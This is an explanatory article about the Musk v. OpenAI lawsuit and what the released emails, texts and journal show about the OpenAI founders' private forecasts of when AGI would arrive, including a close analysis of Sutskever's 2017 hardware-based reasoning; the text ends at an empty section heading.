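# What OpenAI's founders privately expected about the arrival of AGI, as shown by the Musk v. OpenAI records

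## What was the lawsuit, and how did the founders' private messages become public?

*Musk v. OpenAI* is a lawsuit about the founding of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. The case depended on what the founders had promised one another, so each side searched the founders' old emails and text messages for evidence and published what helped it. Besides arguments about shares and control, the messages contain dated guesses that the founders shared with each other about when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The lawsuit was not about these guesses.

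### The terms and the people

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. The founders discussed it for years without defining it, and used various names for it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection on the web forum LessWrong, reproduces a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed to Musk a laboratory that would "create the first general AI". In a February 2016 exchange, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote of "full human level AI", while Musk wrote of a "deep mind". By the summer of 2017 they were using the term "AGI". OpenAI did not publish a definition until April 2018, in its statement of principles, the Charter. The most explicit forecasts had already been written by then, so the dates in different emails may refer to different kinds of AI.

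Compute is the amount of calculation available for training AI systems. Most of it comes from graphics processors (GPUs), chips originally designed for video-game graphics that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI had 600 GPUs and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He expected the equipment to cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run over the following year. Much of the founders' argument about money, and therefore about a for-profit company, was about compute.

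The founders saw DeepMind as their main competitor. Google had bought the London laboratory, led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. When the emails were written, DeepMind was separate from Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, but the two have since merged into Google DeepMind. The worry about Google goes back to the first message in the collection, dated 25 May 2015, in which Altman told Musk that AI was almost certainly coming anyway and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

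Musk was running Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX at the time. He was co-chair of OpenAI until February 2018 and an important early donor. An Associated Press report published by OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), put his contribution at $38 million, while Law360 reported that he says OpenAI tricked him into donating $45 million. Altman was president of Y Combinator ("YC" in the emails), a Silicon Valley firm that funds young companies. Brockman, the chief technology officer, handled much of the practical business and wrote to Musk about job offers, salaries and drafts of announcements. Sutskever had come from Google and wrote the longest and most technical of the forecasts.

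Shivon Zilis carried messages between Musk and OpenAI. The blog post *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) described her as a "liaison" between them in 2017. She later sat on OpenAI's board. She has also helped run several of Musk's businesses and is the mother of four of his children (Fortune, 2025). Andrej Karpathy was on the founding research team and was one of the eight people Musk congratulated in a letter on launch day, 11 December 2015. He moved to Tesla in 2017 to lead its AI work, so he was Musk's employee by the time of the January 2018 emails.

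### The course of the case

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, claiming among other things that GPT-4, OpenAI's model from the year before, was already AGI. He withdrew the suit in June without explanation, Fortune reported, and filed a similar one in federal court in August. He later added Zilis as a co-plaintiff, and xAI, the AI company he had started in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, also joined. The case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California.

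Musk's central claim was breach of charitable trust. If a donor gives money for a particular charitable purpose, the recipient may have a legal duty to keep to that purpose. Musk said he had given on two conditions: that OpenAI's work be open source and that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit permanently, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have sole control. Musk also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that Altman and Brockman had kept gains that in fairness were not theirs.

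On 17 October 2025, OpenAI tried to avoid a trial by filing its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). It asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to rule in its favor on the charitable-trust, fraud, constructive-fraud and unjust-enrichment claims, arguing that no material fact was in genuine dispute. At a hearing on 7 January 2026, she said there was "plenty of evidence" to take the fraud claim to a jury. In the ruling that followed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she called the evidence unclear but let the charitable-trust claim go forward.

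The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk testified over three days. Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified, as did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI directors who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. The nine jurors had only an advisory role because claims such as breach of charitable trust fall under equity, a branch of law in which the judge decides and may adopt or reject the jury's recommendation.

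The deadlines for suing decided the case. Musk had three years to sue over a charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He testified that he grasped the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that Musk had been so close to its early affairs that he should have known long before. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gave the cut-off dates for the three counts as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The first two dates are three and two years before Musk's federal suit of August 2024. The third is three years before his amended complaint of November 2024, which added Microsoft as a defendant for allegedly helping OpenAI break the trust.

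On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and adopted it in a written order on 20 May. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) explains that the claim against Microsoft also failed because nobody can be liable for aiding a breach once the claim for the breach itself has failed.

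The jury did not decide the merits. Under the verdict form, jurors first had to decide whether each claim was out of time and, if it was, skip the remaining questions about it. They found both claims out of time, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a trust, whether anyone had been unjustly enriched, or OpenAI's counter-accusation that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival. The documents and testimony are evidence of what the founders intended or believed in 2017, but the court made no finding of fact about it.

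Musk announced an appeal within hours and called the result a "calendar technicality". A party can normally appeal only after the district court has disposed of the whole case, and other claims, chiefly about competition law, were still pending. On 19 May Musk therefore asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had just lost, which Rule 54(b) of the federal rules of procedure permits if she finds no just reason for delay. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal note that follows the court record as far as 10 August 2026, reported that the judge had not entered that judgment and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. Going into December 2026, he appears not to have filed the appeal, though a filing in the autumn that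 drew little notice is possible.

If Musk does appeal, he will have difficulty winning, because appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's findings of fact when the evidence supports them. The judge said after the verdict that the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact, with "a substantial amount of evidence" behind the jury's answer, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

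The appeal already before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, is from a different case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge dismissed that case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal anything. A third dispute, over the place of ChatGPT on Apple's phones, is due for trial in Texas on 15 March 2027. In the Oakland case, Musk's competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still outstanding, and on 1 July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the whole case.

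### How the messages came out

The public did not get the founders' correspondence all at once, and no neutral party assembled it. Documents came out in five stages.

| When | Who chose the documents | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | OpenAI | A blog post with a few emails, in reply to Musk's first suit |
| November 2024 | Musk and his lawyers | Court filings with emails among Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever |
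| 13 December 2024 | OpenAI | A blog post with a timeline, emails and text messages |
| Before the trial | The court, from material the parties had filed | Evidence that had been under seal |
| From 29 April 2026 | Each side, for its own case | Trial exhibits |

The most explicit statements about when AGI might come are in emails from February 2016, July 2017 and January 2018. *OpenAI Email Archives* marks all three with a paper clip, its sign for emails taken from OpenAI's own blog posts. So OpenAI, the defendant, voluntarily made the founders' timelines public.

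In December 2024, OpenAI published a post responding to what it called Musk's "fourth attempt in less than a year to reframe his claims". OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company in 2017 and had left when he could not control it. The post includes the exchange of 19 February 2016, in which Musk estimated DeepMind's chances, and Sutskever's long email of 12 July 2017, both under a heading about the billions of dollars OpenAI would need for compute. OpenAI did not comment on the 2016 exchange. From the 2017 email it highlighted one sentence, about the need to raise hardware spending every year and the belief that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware altogether. It did not mention the span of years for AGI that Sutskever had given a few paragraphs earlier.

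The post's timeline includes January 2018 for a similar reason. That entry records Musk's view that OpenAI was certain to fail unless it merged with Tesla, and the entry for December 2018 has him telling the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI was glad to publish these predictions because they were Musk's and they were about OpenAI. Its lead lawyer, William Savitt, was still using them after the verdict, when he spoke outside the courthouse of Musk's "long history of very bad predictions" about the company. The predicted dates for AGI became public as a by-product of this argument.

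The emails without the paper clip came through the court case and have a different emphasis. They include Altman's first proposal of May 2015, his warning on launch day that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's new staff, and a message of 22 February 2016 in which Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". These emails are useful to a plaintiff who says he gave his money to a charity with a public mission. They contain a good deal about fear of Google, but less about when AGI might arrive or how likely it was.

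Even the emails that OpenAI published at length are incomplete. Black bars cover part of Musk's message of February 2016 and a large block at the end of Sutskever's of July 2017. The February exchange has the subject line "Re: Followup thoughts", and when Musk agrees that hiring weak talent would do no good, he seems to be replying to something that OpenAI left out. How far such omissions distort the picture of what the founders believed is discussed later.

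The text messages are fewer and rougher. On the evening of 13 July 2017, Zilis asked Brockman how a meeting with Musk had gone. He answered "Went well!" and typed out his notes. He wrote that Musk "said do what we need to do" about GPUs. Musk also thought that a nonprofit had been right at the start but might not be right any longer, and Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. OpenAI published this exchange for the remark about structure, but Brockman's notes, written the same day without a lawyer present, also show how readily Musk then accepted the case for more hardware.

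Lawyers on both sides had filed much more evidence with the court by the end of 2025, some of it under seal, and OpenAI's motion for summary judgment was public only in redacted form. The court unsealed part of this evidence before the trial. Jurors saw "hundreds of pieces of evidence" at the trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and exhibits became available to the public from 29 April. The February 2016 and July 2017 forecasts had been public for sixteen months by then.

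## How soon did the founders privately think AGI might come?

The founders seldom put a date on AGI. In their messages from 2015 to 2018, they wrote a great deal about what AGI would do and who should control it, but only Musk (February 2016), Sutskever (July 2017) and Brockman (January 2018) gave a number of years for its arrival, each of them once. Only Sutskever plainly forecast when AGI itself could exist, which he thought could be between 2023 and 2025 if hardware improved as fast as he hoped. Musk was estimating one competitor's chances, and Brockman was reporting what he and Sutskever could persuade potential donors to believe.

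### Urgency without a date, 2015

The earliest statement is Altman's email to Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a transcription from the court record, gives it in full. Altman thought the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". He proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI" and guessed that they could recruit many of the top fifty or so people. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

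Altman was nearly certain in his email that AI would come, but he gave no deadline, so he could have expected AGI in 2025 or in 2100. His comparison with the Manhattan Project, which produced an atomic bomb in about three years, does little to narrow that range. He used the project as a model for gathering scientists under one roof and wrote nothing about how long their work might take.

Musk came a little closer to a date in November 2015, when he explained why he would give the new laboratory time that he might otherwise spend on SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed that AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", he wrote, "then action should follow belief" (listed as Exhibit 12 in Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, The Verge's running list of trial exhibits). Musk did not explain how near "near-term" was. He was also ranking AI against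 other dangers, and he could have ranked it first without expecting it soon.

On 2 January 2016, Sutskever instead tied a change of policy to how near AI was, without guessing when it would arrive. Musk had forwarded a message from Hassabis, who objected to OpenAI's enthusiasm for publishing everything. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open "as we get closer to building AI", according to Exhibit 516 in a later version of The Verge's list, *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026). OpenAI's Charter took a similar approach two years later.

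### Musk's odds on DeepMind, February 2016

In an email to Sutskever on 19 February 2016, copied to Brockman and Altman, Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought that in two to three years (February 2018 to February 2019) it might not get past 50% but would probably get past 10%.

These bounds are very loose. If DeepMind's chance of success were the same every year, a 50% chance over two years would make success as likely as not by February 2018, while a 10% chance over three years would put that point almost twenty years away, near the end of 2035. Musk thought the chance was growing, so the later date should be somewhat earlier, but his estimate is still consistent with almost any opinion about AGI except that it was impossible or already here. He may instead have meant that by 2018 or 2019 an observer would give DeepMind better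 than one chance in ten of succeeding eventually, in which case his numbers imply no date for that success. The wording allows this reading, though a deadline fits better with his alarm about the company.

It is also unclear what Musk was predicting. He did not define "deep mind", a play on the company's name. In the paragraph before, he had complained that AI researchers were taking a long time to "figure out concepts", a problem that did not sound "super hard" to him, and had suggested linking many neural networks together. He may therefore have meant a system that could form and use concepts. That would have been a great advance in 2016, but well short of a machine as capable as people across most intellectual work. The line that OpenAI blacked out comes directly before the estimate and may have clarified what he meant.

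Still, AGI is probably the better guess at what Musk meant. Three days later he wrote of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and a system that could rule the world would have to be at least as capable as people. Sutskever, who had the whole email, replied by discussing what stood between the field and "full human level AI", so he seems to have taken Musk to mean something similar. But Musk did not use the word "AGI" when he gave a 10% to 50% chance by 2019, so anyone who reports this as a forecast of AGI is adding the word.

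Musk also gave a reason to discount his own figures. Right after them, he wrote that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That rule is sensible for planning a company, since being surprised by a strong rival is worse than preparing for one, but it is a poor way to make an accurate forecast. Musk may have believed the 10%, or he may have chosen it as a prudent number to plan around. He then immediately argued for urgent hiring.

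Sutskever replied at 10:28 the same morning. He did not dispute the percentages or offer his own, but he wrote that solving "concepts" would not be enough to produce AI. Researchers would also have to solve unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task to do another) and lifetime learning (continuing to learn without starting again). He also wrote that the field was "doing pretty badly with language right now". He thought there could be significant progress on these problems "in the coming years", but gave no more specific timeline.

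In 2016, Sutskever thought the main obstacle was that "we lack key ideas", and he did not estimate when those ideas would arrive. He added that computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell. He thought large clusters of machines were worth having but mattered less than the top people who produced powerful ideas. The only timeline he committed to was six to nine months for OpenAI's existing staff to produce a "conventionally significant result" in research, which Musk had asked for.

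### Sutskever's four years, July 2017

Seventeen months later, Sutskever did give dates in an email titled "The business of building AGI", which he sent to Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017. Altman is not listed as a recipient. The forecast is one long sentence with two steps.

The first step concerns hardware. "In as little as four years", he wrote, each overnight experiment could use so much compute that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", provided that the researchers had the right algorithm. The second step is working out that algorithm, which he wrote would take "2–4 further years" of experiments with that much compute. Four years from the email is July 2021, and adding the further two to four years gives July 2023 to July 2025.

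Sutskever expected enough compute for AGI in four years at the earliest, so the common summary that he expected AGI itself in four years is wrong. AGI in 2021 would also have required someone to have the right algorithm already, and he evidently did not think anyone did, because the same email listed several key ideas that were still missing. The dates 2023–2025 are the early end of his forecast, not the central estimate they are commonly taken for, because he wrote "as little as" and never gave a latest date. Elsewhere in the email he expected the rapid growth of hardware to last "four to five years". If the necessary compute had taken five years to arrive, the same calculation would have given July 2024 to July 2026.

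He was also more confident that the missing algorithm would be found than that the hardware would be ready. He wrote that the compute would "feasibly" be available and that there would be a "chance", but that finding the algorithm "will actually happen". His 2016 email had treated ideas as the scarce ingredient and compute as secondary, but by July 2017 he thought that enough compute would bring the ideas within a few years. He based this on the history of neural networks and on self-play, the training of AI agents against copies of themselves. He gave no probability for the whole forecast, and "an actual chance" could mean 5% or 40%.

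Despite those limits, Sutskever's email is the best evidence of a private timeline. He named AGI, gave timeframes for both steps and explained why he chose them. He was also the founder best placed to make a technical judgment. But he used the same email to ask for money for a cluster of 5,000 GPUs and more staff, and a short timeline made that request more pressing.

None of the others is on record as accepting or rejecting the dates. Brockman's notes on his meeting with Musk the next day contain nothing about when AGI might come.

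On 21 July, nine days after the forecast, Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Brockman replied with a three-stage path: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)". He did not explain what would bring the government in, and OpenAI blacked out the text that followed. If he meant a state takeover once AGI was close, the question marks may show that he did not want to write down a year, even though he had read Sutskever's dates the week before. But this is a guess, and he may simply have had no idea when a government would act.

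### Control, Mars and Brockman's journal, autumn 2017

The founders negotiated over a for-profit company during the next months, and one term under discussion hints indirectly at the timing of AGI. On 28 August 2017, Zilis sent Musk a summary of a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. Their "non-negotiable" demand was an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI "if it's created". To meet it, Musk would have to accept sharing power over the company more widely after the first two to three years, a period that would have ended between August 2019 and August 2020.

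Brockman and Sutskever were prepared to let Musk run the company until about 2020, but this is weak evidence that they did not expect AGI before then. Three weeks later, in an email to Musk and Altman on 20 September, they admitted that they had not worked out the consequences of their own timeline. They called themselves careless about what control would mean for the world. "Because it seemed so hubristic", they wrote, they had not seriously considered "the implications of success". Two to three years may simply have been a convenient length for a business agreement. Even so, a date after 2020 would fit Sutskever's July email, in which the hardware arrived in 2021 at the earliest.

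Brockman's journal is a more private source than any email, because he was not trying to persuade a recipient. Musk's lawyers obtained it for the lawsuit and quoted short passages, and OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The entry for 6 November 2017 has two remarks relevant to when AGI might arrive, but neither includes a year.

Brockman's notes on a talk with Zilis about money include a question about Musk's expectations. Zilis had asked how a nonprofit could raise billions. According to the notes, Musk would not risk his own fortune or give up on Mars, where he wanted to build a city. Brockman then wrote, "if he really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first" and change everything, "then why not?" He wrote in fragments without quotation marks, so the question may be Zilis's or his own. Whoever asked it took Musk to believe, or to claim, that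 AGI would come before people settled Mars, but gave no date for either. The question was also a complaint that Musk's spending did not match his stated belief.

The other remark is a "hypothesis: after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world". OpenAI was then working on a robot hand and on a system that could play the five-against-five version of Dota 2. Brockman most likely meant that donors and investors would treat OpenAI differently after two impressive demonstrations, rather than that AGI would be close. The line before the remark is about wanting to see "the fundraising landscape", and the line after it is about needing at most $150 million for 2018.

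### Brockman's ten years, January 2018

On 31 January 2018, Musk told the others that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Brockman replied that evening, copying Sutskever, Altman and Zilis. In a section on fundraising, he wrote that recent conversations with possible backers had shown that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that "AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years". He said these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

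Ten years from the email is January 2028, and the sign before the number makes that the latest date. But Brockman was reporting that he and Sutskever had persuaded people that AGI *can* happen within ten years, which someone could accept whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%. Forecasters usually summarize a timeline by its median, the date by which they think the event has an even chance of having happened. Brockman did not give a median for himself, for Sutskever, or for the people they had convinced.

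The line is still some evidence of the two men's own views. Unless they were misleading their backers, they thought AGI by January 2028 was a real possibility. Sutskever's range of 2023–2025 falls within the ten years, so they may have been giving outsiders a more cautious version of what he had told Musk in July. The line fits equally well with their having become less optimistic since then, or with Brockman never having shared Sutskever's dates.

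Musk had just written that the only possible paths were "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", and that the first would need a large increase in donations. Brockman had a reason to put the point favorably, since he was trying to show that the money was available. In the same email, he made the bolder claim that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", in the next three years, or by January 2021. He may have wanted safety solved before the compute for AGI became available, but he did not connect the two dates.

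Karpathy, by then at Tesla, also wrote to Musk that night that he could see nothing other than Tesla with the potential to give OpenAI capital on Google's scale "within a decade", but this was a timeline for funding. He strongly suspected that AGI would require a great deal of compute, and that compute might even be enough, but he did not write when he expected AGI to arrive.

### The Charter's two years, April 2018

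Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's Charter on 2 April 2018, and the final version, Exhibit 24 at the trial, is dated 9 April. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. In the draft, it therefore promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years". The two-year period is part of the condition for helping another project, not a prediction of when AGI would arrive.

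The April 2018 promise sets out what OpenAI would do if a rival's chances of building AGI became good enough. It does not predict that anyone would build AGI by April 2020. The two-year period starts whenever that condition is met, which could be in 2019, in 2060 or never, so staff who disagreed completely about timelines could all have signed the promise. At most, it shows that OpenAI's leaders thought the situation likely enough to be worth a rule.

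The founders could have put DeepMind's chances above the 50% trigger and still felt free to compete with it. The promise to stop competing covered only projects that shared OpenAI's aims and took safety seriously, and the founders had written in September 2017 that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". OpenAI's continued competition with DeepMind therefore doesn't prove that it thought DeepMind's chances were below the trigger.

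Unlike the earlier emails, the draft defined AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most "economically-valuable creative work", but it gave no date for its arrival.

### A worry about Dota, April 2018

On 23 April 2018 Zilis sent Musk another update, based on a conversation with Altman. She wrote that the five-against-five Dota system was doing better than expected, and that the sharp rise in its performance was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

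Musk heard this third-hand. Unnamed people at OpenAI were worried, Altman seems to have told Zilis, and she passed it on with an "apparently". In the same email, she said she had moved most of her OpenAI hours to Tesla and to Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, so she was less likely than before to have heard the staff herself. She did not give the old timeline or the new one, so the staff could have moved from 2040 to 2035, or from 2025 to 2023.

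The email is also useful because the worry came from results and was not part of a pitch for GPUs. It suggests that some staff had timelines definite enough to change when a system improved faster than they expected. It would be stronger evidence if one of them had written it down.

The messages from later in 2018 are vaguer about AGI. On 31 August Altman sent Musk the terms for investors in the planned for-profit company. He wrote that he did not intend to take a share himself, but might change his mind if OpenAI turned out to be heading for a valuable product other than AGI. He therefore allowed for the possibility that OpenAI would never build AGI. The terms included a warning to investors that it would be difficult to know what role money would play "in a post-AGI world". Neither document gives a date for AGI. In December Musk put the probability that OpenAI would be relevant compared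 with Google at 0% without a dramatic change, but he did not estimate when either company would reach AGI.

### What the 2026 trial added

No further dated forecast of AGI from 2015–2018 has turned up in the exhibits, journal extracts and reports of testimony that became public in 2026. The Verge's list covers the exhibits released from 29 April to 1 May, and its only new remarks about timing, such as Musk's "near-term" threat, give no dates. The two most explicit forecasts, from February 2016 and July 2017, are not on the list. Both sides were fighting over structure, money and control, and may not have needed those forecasts.

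After the verdict, the journalist Rich Stanton went through the released documents for PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. The passages he quotes concern the nonprofit promise and who would control AGI. Some of the documents are undated. Stanton could only guess that one about becoming "kings of this industry", which he took to be Altman's, came from around 2018. If such a document contained a forecast, nobody could confidently convert it into a calendar year.

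Altman told the court that the founders had not thought AGI could be "under the control of any one person", according to Fortune (2026). Local News Matters reported that Brockman described "intense" talks in 2017 about raising money for AGI. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Brockman about his journal, focusing on an entry in which Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

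A forecast could still exist in the parts of the journal that neither side published, or in testimony that reporters skipped because it did not affect the verdict. Sutskever's deposition, which partly covered Altman's firing in 2023, would be a natural place to look. For now, the dated record is the three statements that OpenAI published in December 2024, and the other statements provide context.

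| Date | Writer and recipient | Statement | Calendar date implied | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman to Musk | Almost certainly nobody can stop humanity from developing AI | None | Claim that AI is inevitable |
| November 2015 | Musk to Altman | AI is "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat" | None | Expression of concern |
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever to Musk, Altman and Brockman | OpenAI should become less open as it gets closer to building AI | None | Policy condition |
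| 19 February 2016 | Musk to Sutskever, copied to Brockman and Altman | DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" in 2 to 3 years probably passes 10% but may not pass 50% | February 2018 to February 2019 | Forecast about a competitor, possibly not about AGI |
| 19 February 2016 | Sutskever to Musk, copied to Brockman and Altman | The field lacks key ideas | None | Technical judgment |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever to Musk and Brockman | Enough compute for a chance of AGI in as little as 4 years, and the algorithm 2 to 4 years later | Compute from July 2021, AGI from July 2023 to July 2025 | Forecast of an early date |
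| 21 July 2017 | Brockman to Musk, copied to Sutskever | "Government project (when: ??)" | None | Plan |
| 28 August 2017 | Zilis to Musk, reporting Brockman and Sutskever | Musk's control must give way to a wider spread of power after 2 to 3 years | August 2019 to August 2020, for control only | Hearsay about a negotiating term |
| 6 November 2017 | Brockman, in his journal | Musk may think that AGI will come before Mars | None | Private note, speaker unclear |
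| 31 January 2018 | Brockman to Musk, copied to Sutskever, Altman and Zilis | He and Sutskever can convince people that AGI can happen within 10 years | By January 2028 | Sales report |
| 2 April 2018 | Altman to Musk, with the draft Charter | OpenAI would help a suitable rival that had a better-than-even chance of AGI within 2 years | None | Policy condition |
| 23 April 2018 | Zilis to Musk, after talking to Altman | Dota progress made staff worry that AGI would come sooner | None, only "sooner" | Hearsay |
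| 31 August 2018 | Altman to Musk | He might want equity if OpenAI turned out not to be going to build AGI | None | Personal condition |

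## What reasoning lay behind Sutskever's 2017 forecast?

Sutskever argued mainly from hardware. In his July 2017 email, he claimed that computers had been too slow for AGI, that they would soon be thousands of times faster, and that researchers with such machines would work out the missing algorithm. He was right that far more compute would make neural networks much more capable, but wrong about how fast chips would improve, how long researchers would let a model train, and what kind of training would produce the most capable systems. The error about chips affected his dates the most, though companies made up for much of it by spending more.

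### The argument, step by step

Sutskever did not number his claims. In the text that OpenAI published, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Neural networks are among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI. They "were right all along" and lacked only modern hardware.
2. Breakthroughs have consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train, so the speed of hardware limits which breakthroughs are possible.
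3. Hardware for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, will speed up tenfold each year for four to five years.
4. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment could therefore use enough compute for AGI, given the right algorithm.
5. Nobody has that algorithm yet, because several key ideas are missing.
6. Researchers who have enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days will find the right algorithms.
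7. They will need 2 to 4 years of experiments with self-play among many agents.
8. AGI could therefore arrive six to eight years after the email.

Sutskever wrote that his range of 7 to 10 days for an experiment was a claim about human psychology more than about AI. Researchers struggle to keep all the details of a longer experiment in their heads and improve on the last attempt, but if an experiment takes less time, they train a bigger model. Faster hardware therefore leads to larger models, while experiments stay about the same length.

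He listed the missing ideas as questions. He asked how a system could use what it understands about one thing to learn another, for instance by learning to count, then to multiply, then to solve word problems. He also asked how researchers could build curious systems, or systems that discover underlying causes as a scientist does, and how a system could apply familiar concepts in an unfamiliar situation.

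Sutskever connected hardware to ideas by comparing AI to physics. He wrote that physicists with too small a particle accelerator have no chance of figuring out how the universe works, and that with a big enough one they would do it quickly. The first claim is much stronger than the second, because AGI could require fast computers and still not follow from having them. Sutskever's evidence for the second claim was historical, and came mostly from the previous five years, when old ideas had started working on new machines. That record was bound to look encouraging, because it did not include the ideas that still fail on fast machines.

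### One large experiment or many small ones

A month earlier, on 12 June 2017, Sutskever had sent Musk and Brockman the first of his bi-weekly updates, explaining why OpenAI suddenly needed so many more chips. A laboratory can use compute to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly, and he credited the second use with 95% of progress.

Sutskever wrote that the work of many groups had only recently made it possible for GPUs to train a single model together. With 100 GPUs, for example, a laboratory could train one model with about 100 times as much compute as a single GPU could provide in the same time. Before then, each GPU had to train a separate model, so Google's extra machines only let it run more experiments, and an academic laboratory could still compete. Now the smallest competitive cluster was 10 to 100 times larger.

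This helps explain why Sutskever ranked clusters below ideas in February 2016 but put hardware first by the summer of 2017. He may not have changed his mind about what matters in research, since a cluster could now do something it couldn't before.

Sutskever used OpenAI's Dota system as his example. Each experiment on the one-against-one game already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even with very small networks. For the five-against-five game, he wanted to run fewer experiments, each at least ten times larger. He asked for ten times as many GPUs within one to two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to ensure that compute was "not a constraint".

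The 95% figure looks too high given how OpenAI later spent its money. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Sutskever was estimating shares of progress, not of cost, and some of those experiments were probably large themselves. Still, OpenAI would be unlikely to spend nine-tenths of its research compute outside the final runs if it learned so little from its other experiments.

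### The arithmetic of four years

The compute used in an experiment is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the time they run. Sutskever treated the time as roughly fixed and expected the speed to rise tenfold a year, which gives a 10,000-fold increase over four years and 100,000-fold over five. Under Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, the gain over four years would be about fourfold.

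If "overnight" means twelve hours, hardware 10,000 times faster could do in one night what would take the same number of 2017 chips almost 14 years. That is 500 to 700 times the compute of a 7-to-10-day experiment in 2017. More chips would raise the figure.

Sutskever never wrote how much compute AGI needs, so the arithmetic alone does not produce his four-year forecast. It shows how much faster the machines would be by July 2021, and he judged that this might be enough. In its first public reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had begun calculating in early 2017 how much compute an AGI might plausibly require, but it did not include the calculation. Sutskever may have had a threshold from that work in mind, or he may have chosen four years because he could not see the hardware trend going much further.

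His reference to overnight experiments also fits badly with his rule about 7 to 10 days. A run of that length lasts 14 to 20 times as long as a night, so it could do the same computation on hardware 14 to 20 times slower. If hardware speed grew tenfold each year, that slower hardware would arrive 14 to 16 months sooner. By his own premises, a normal experiment would therefore have had enough compute for AGI by the spring of 2020. He may have been leaving a margin, or "waking up to AGI" may just have been a vivid way to put it.

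Sutskever's email gives no calculation for the further 2 to 4 years. He seems to have extrapolated from how quickly the field had moved since 2012. He did not argue from the number of attempts at the algorithm that this period would allow.

Sutskever expected self-play to work, and in the June update he called it "magical", because an agent that plays copies of itself always faces an opponent of its own strength. The opponent improves as the agent does, so the agent can keep winning only by becoming more intelligent "without bound". A game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy, so researchers would get "something out of nothing". Brockman still held this view the following January, when he told Musk that Dota and DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo had validated self-play as a credible path.

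### What OpenAI would have to buy

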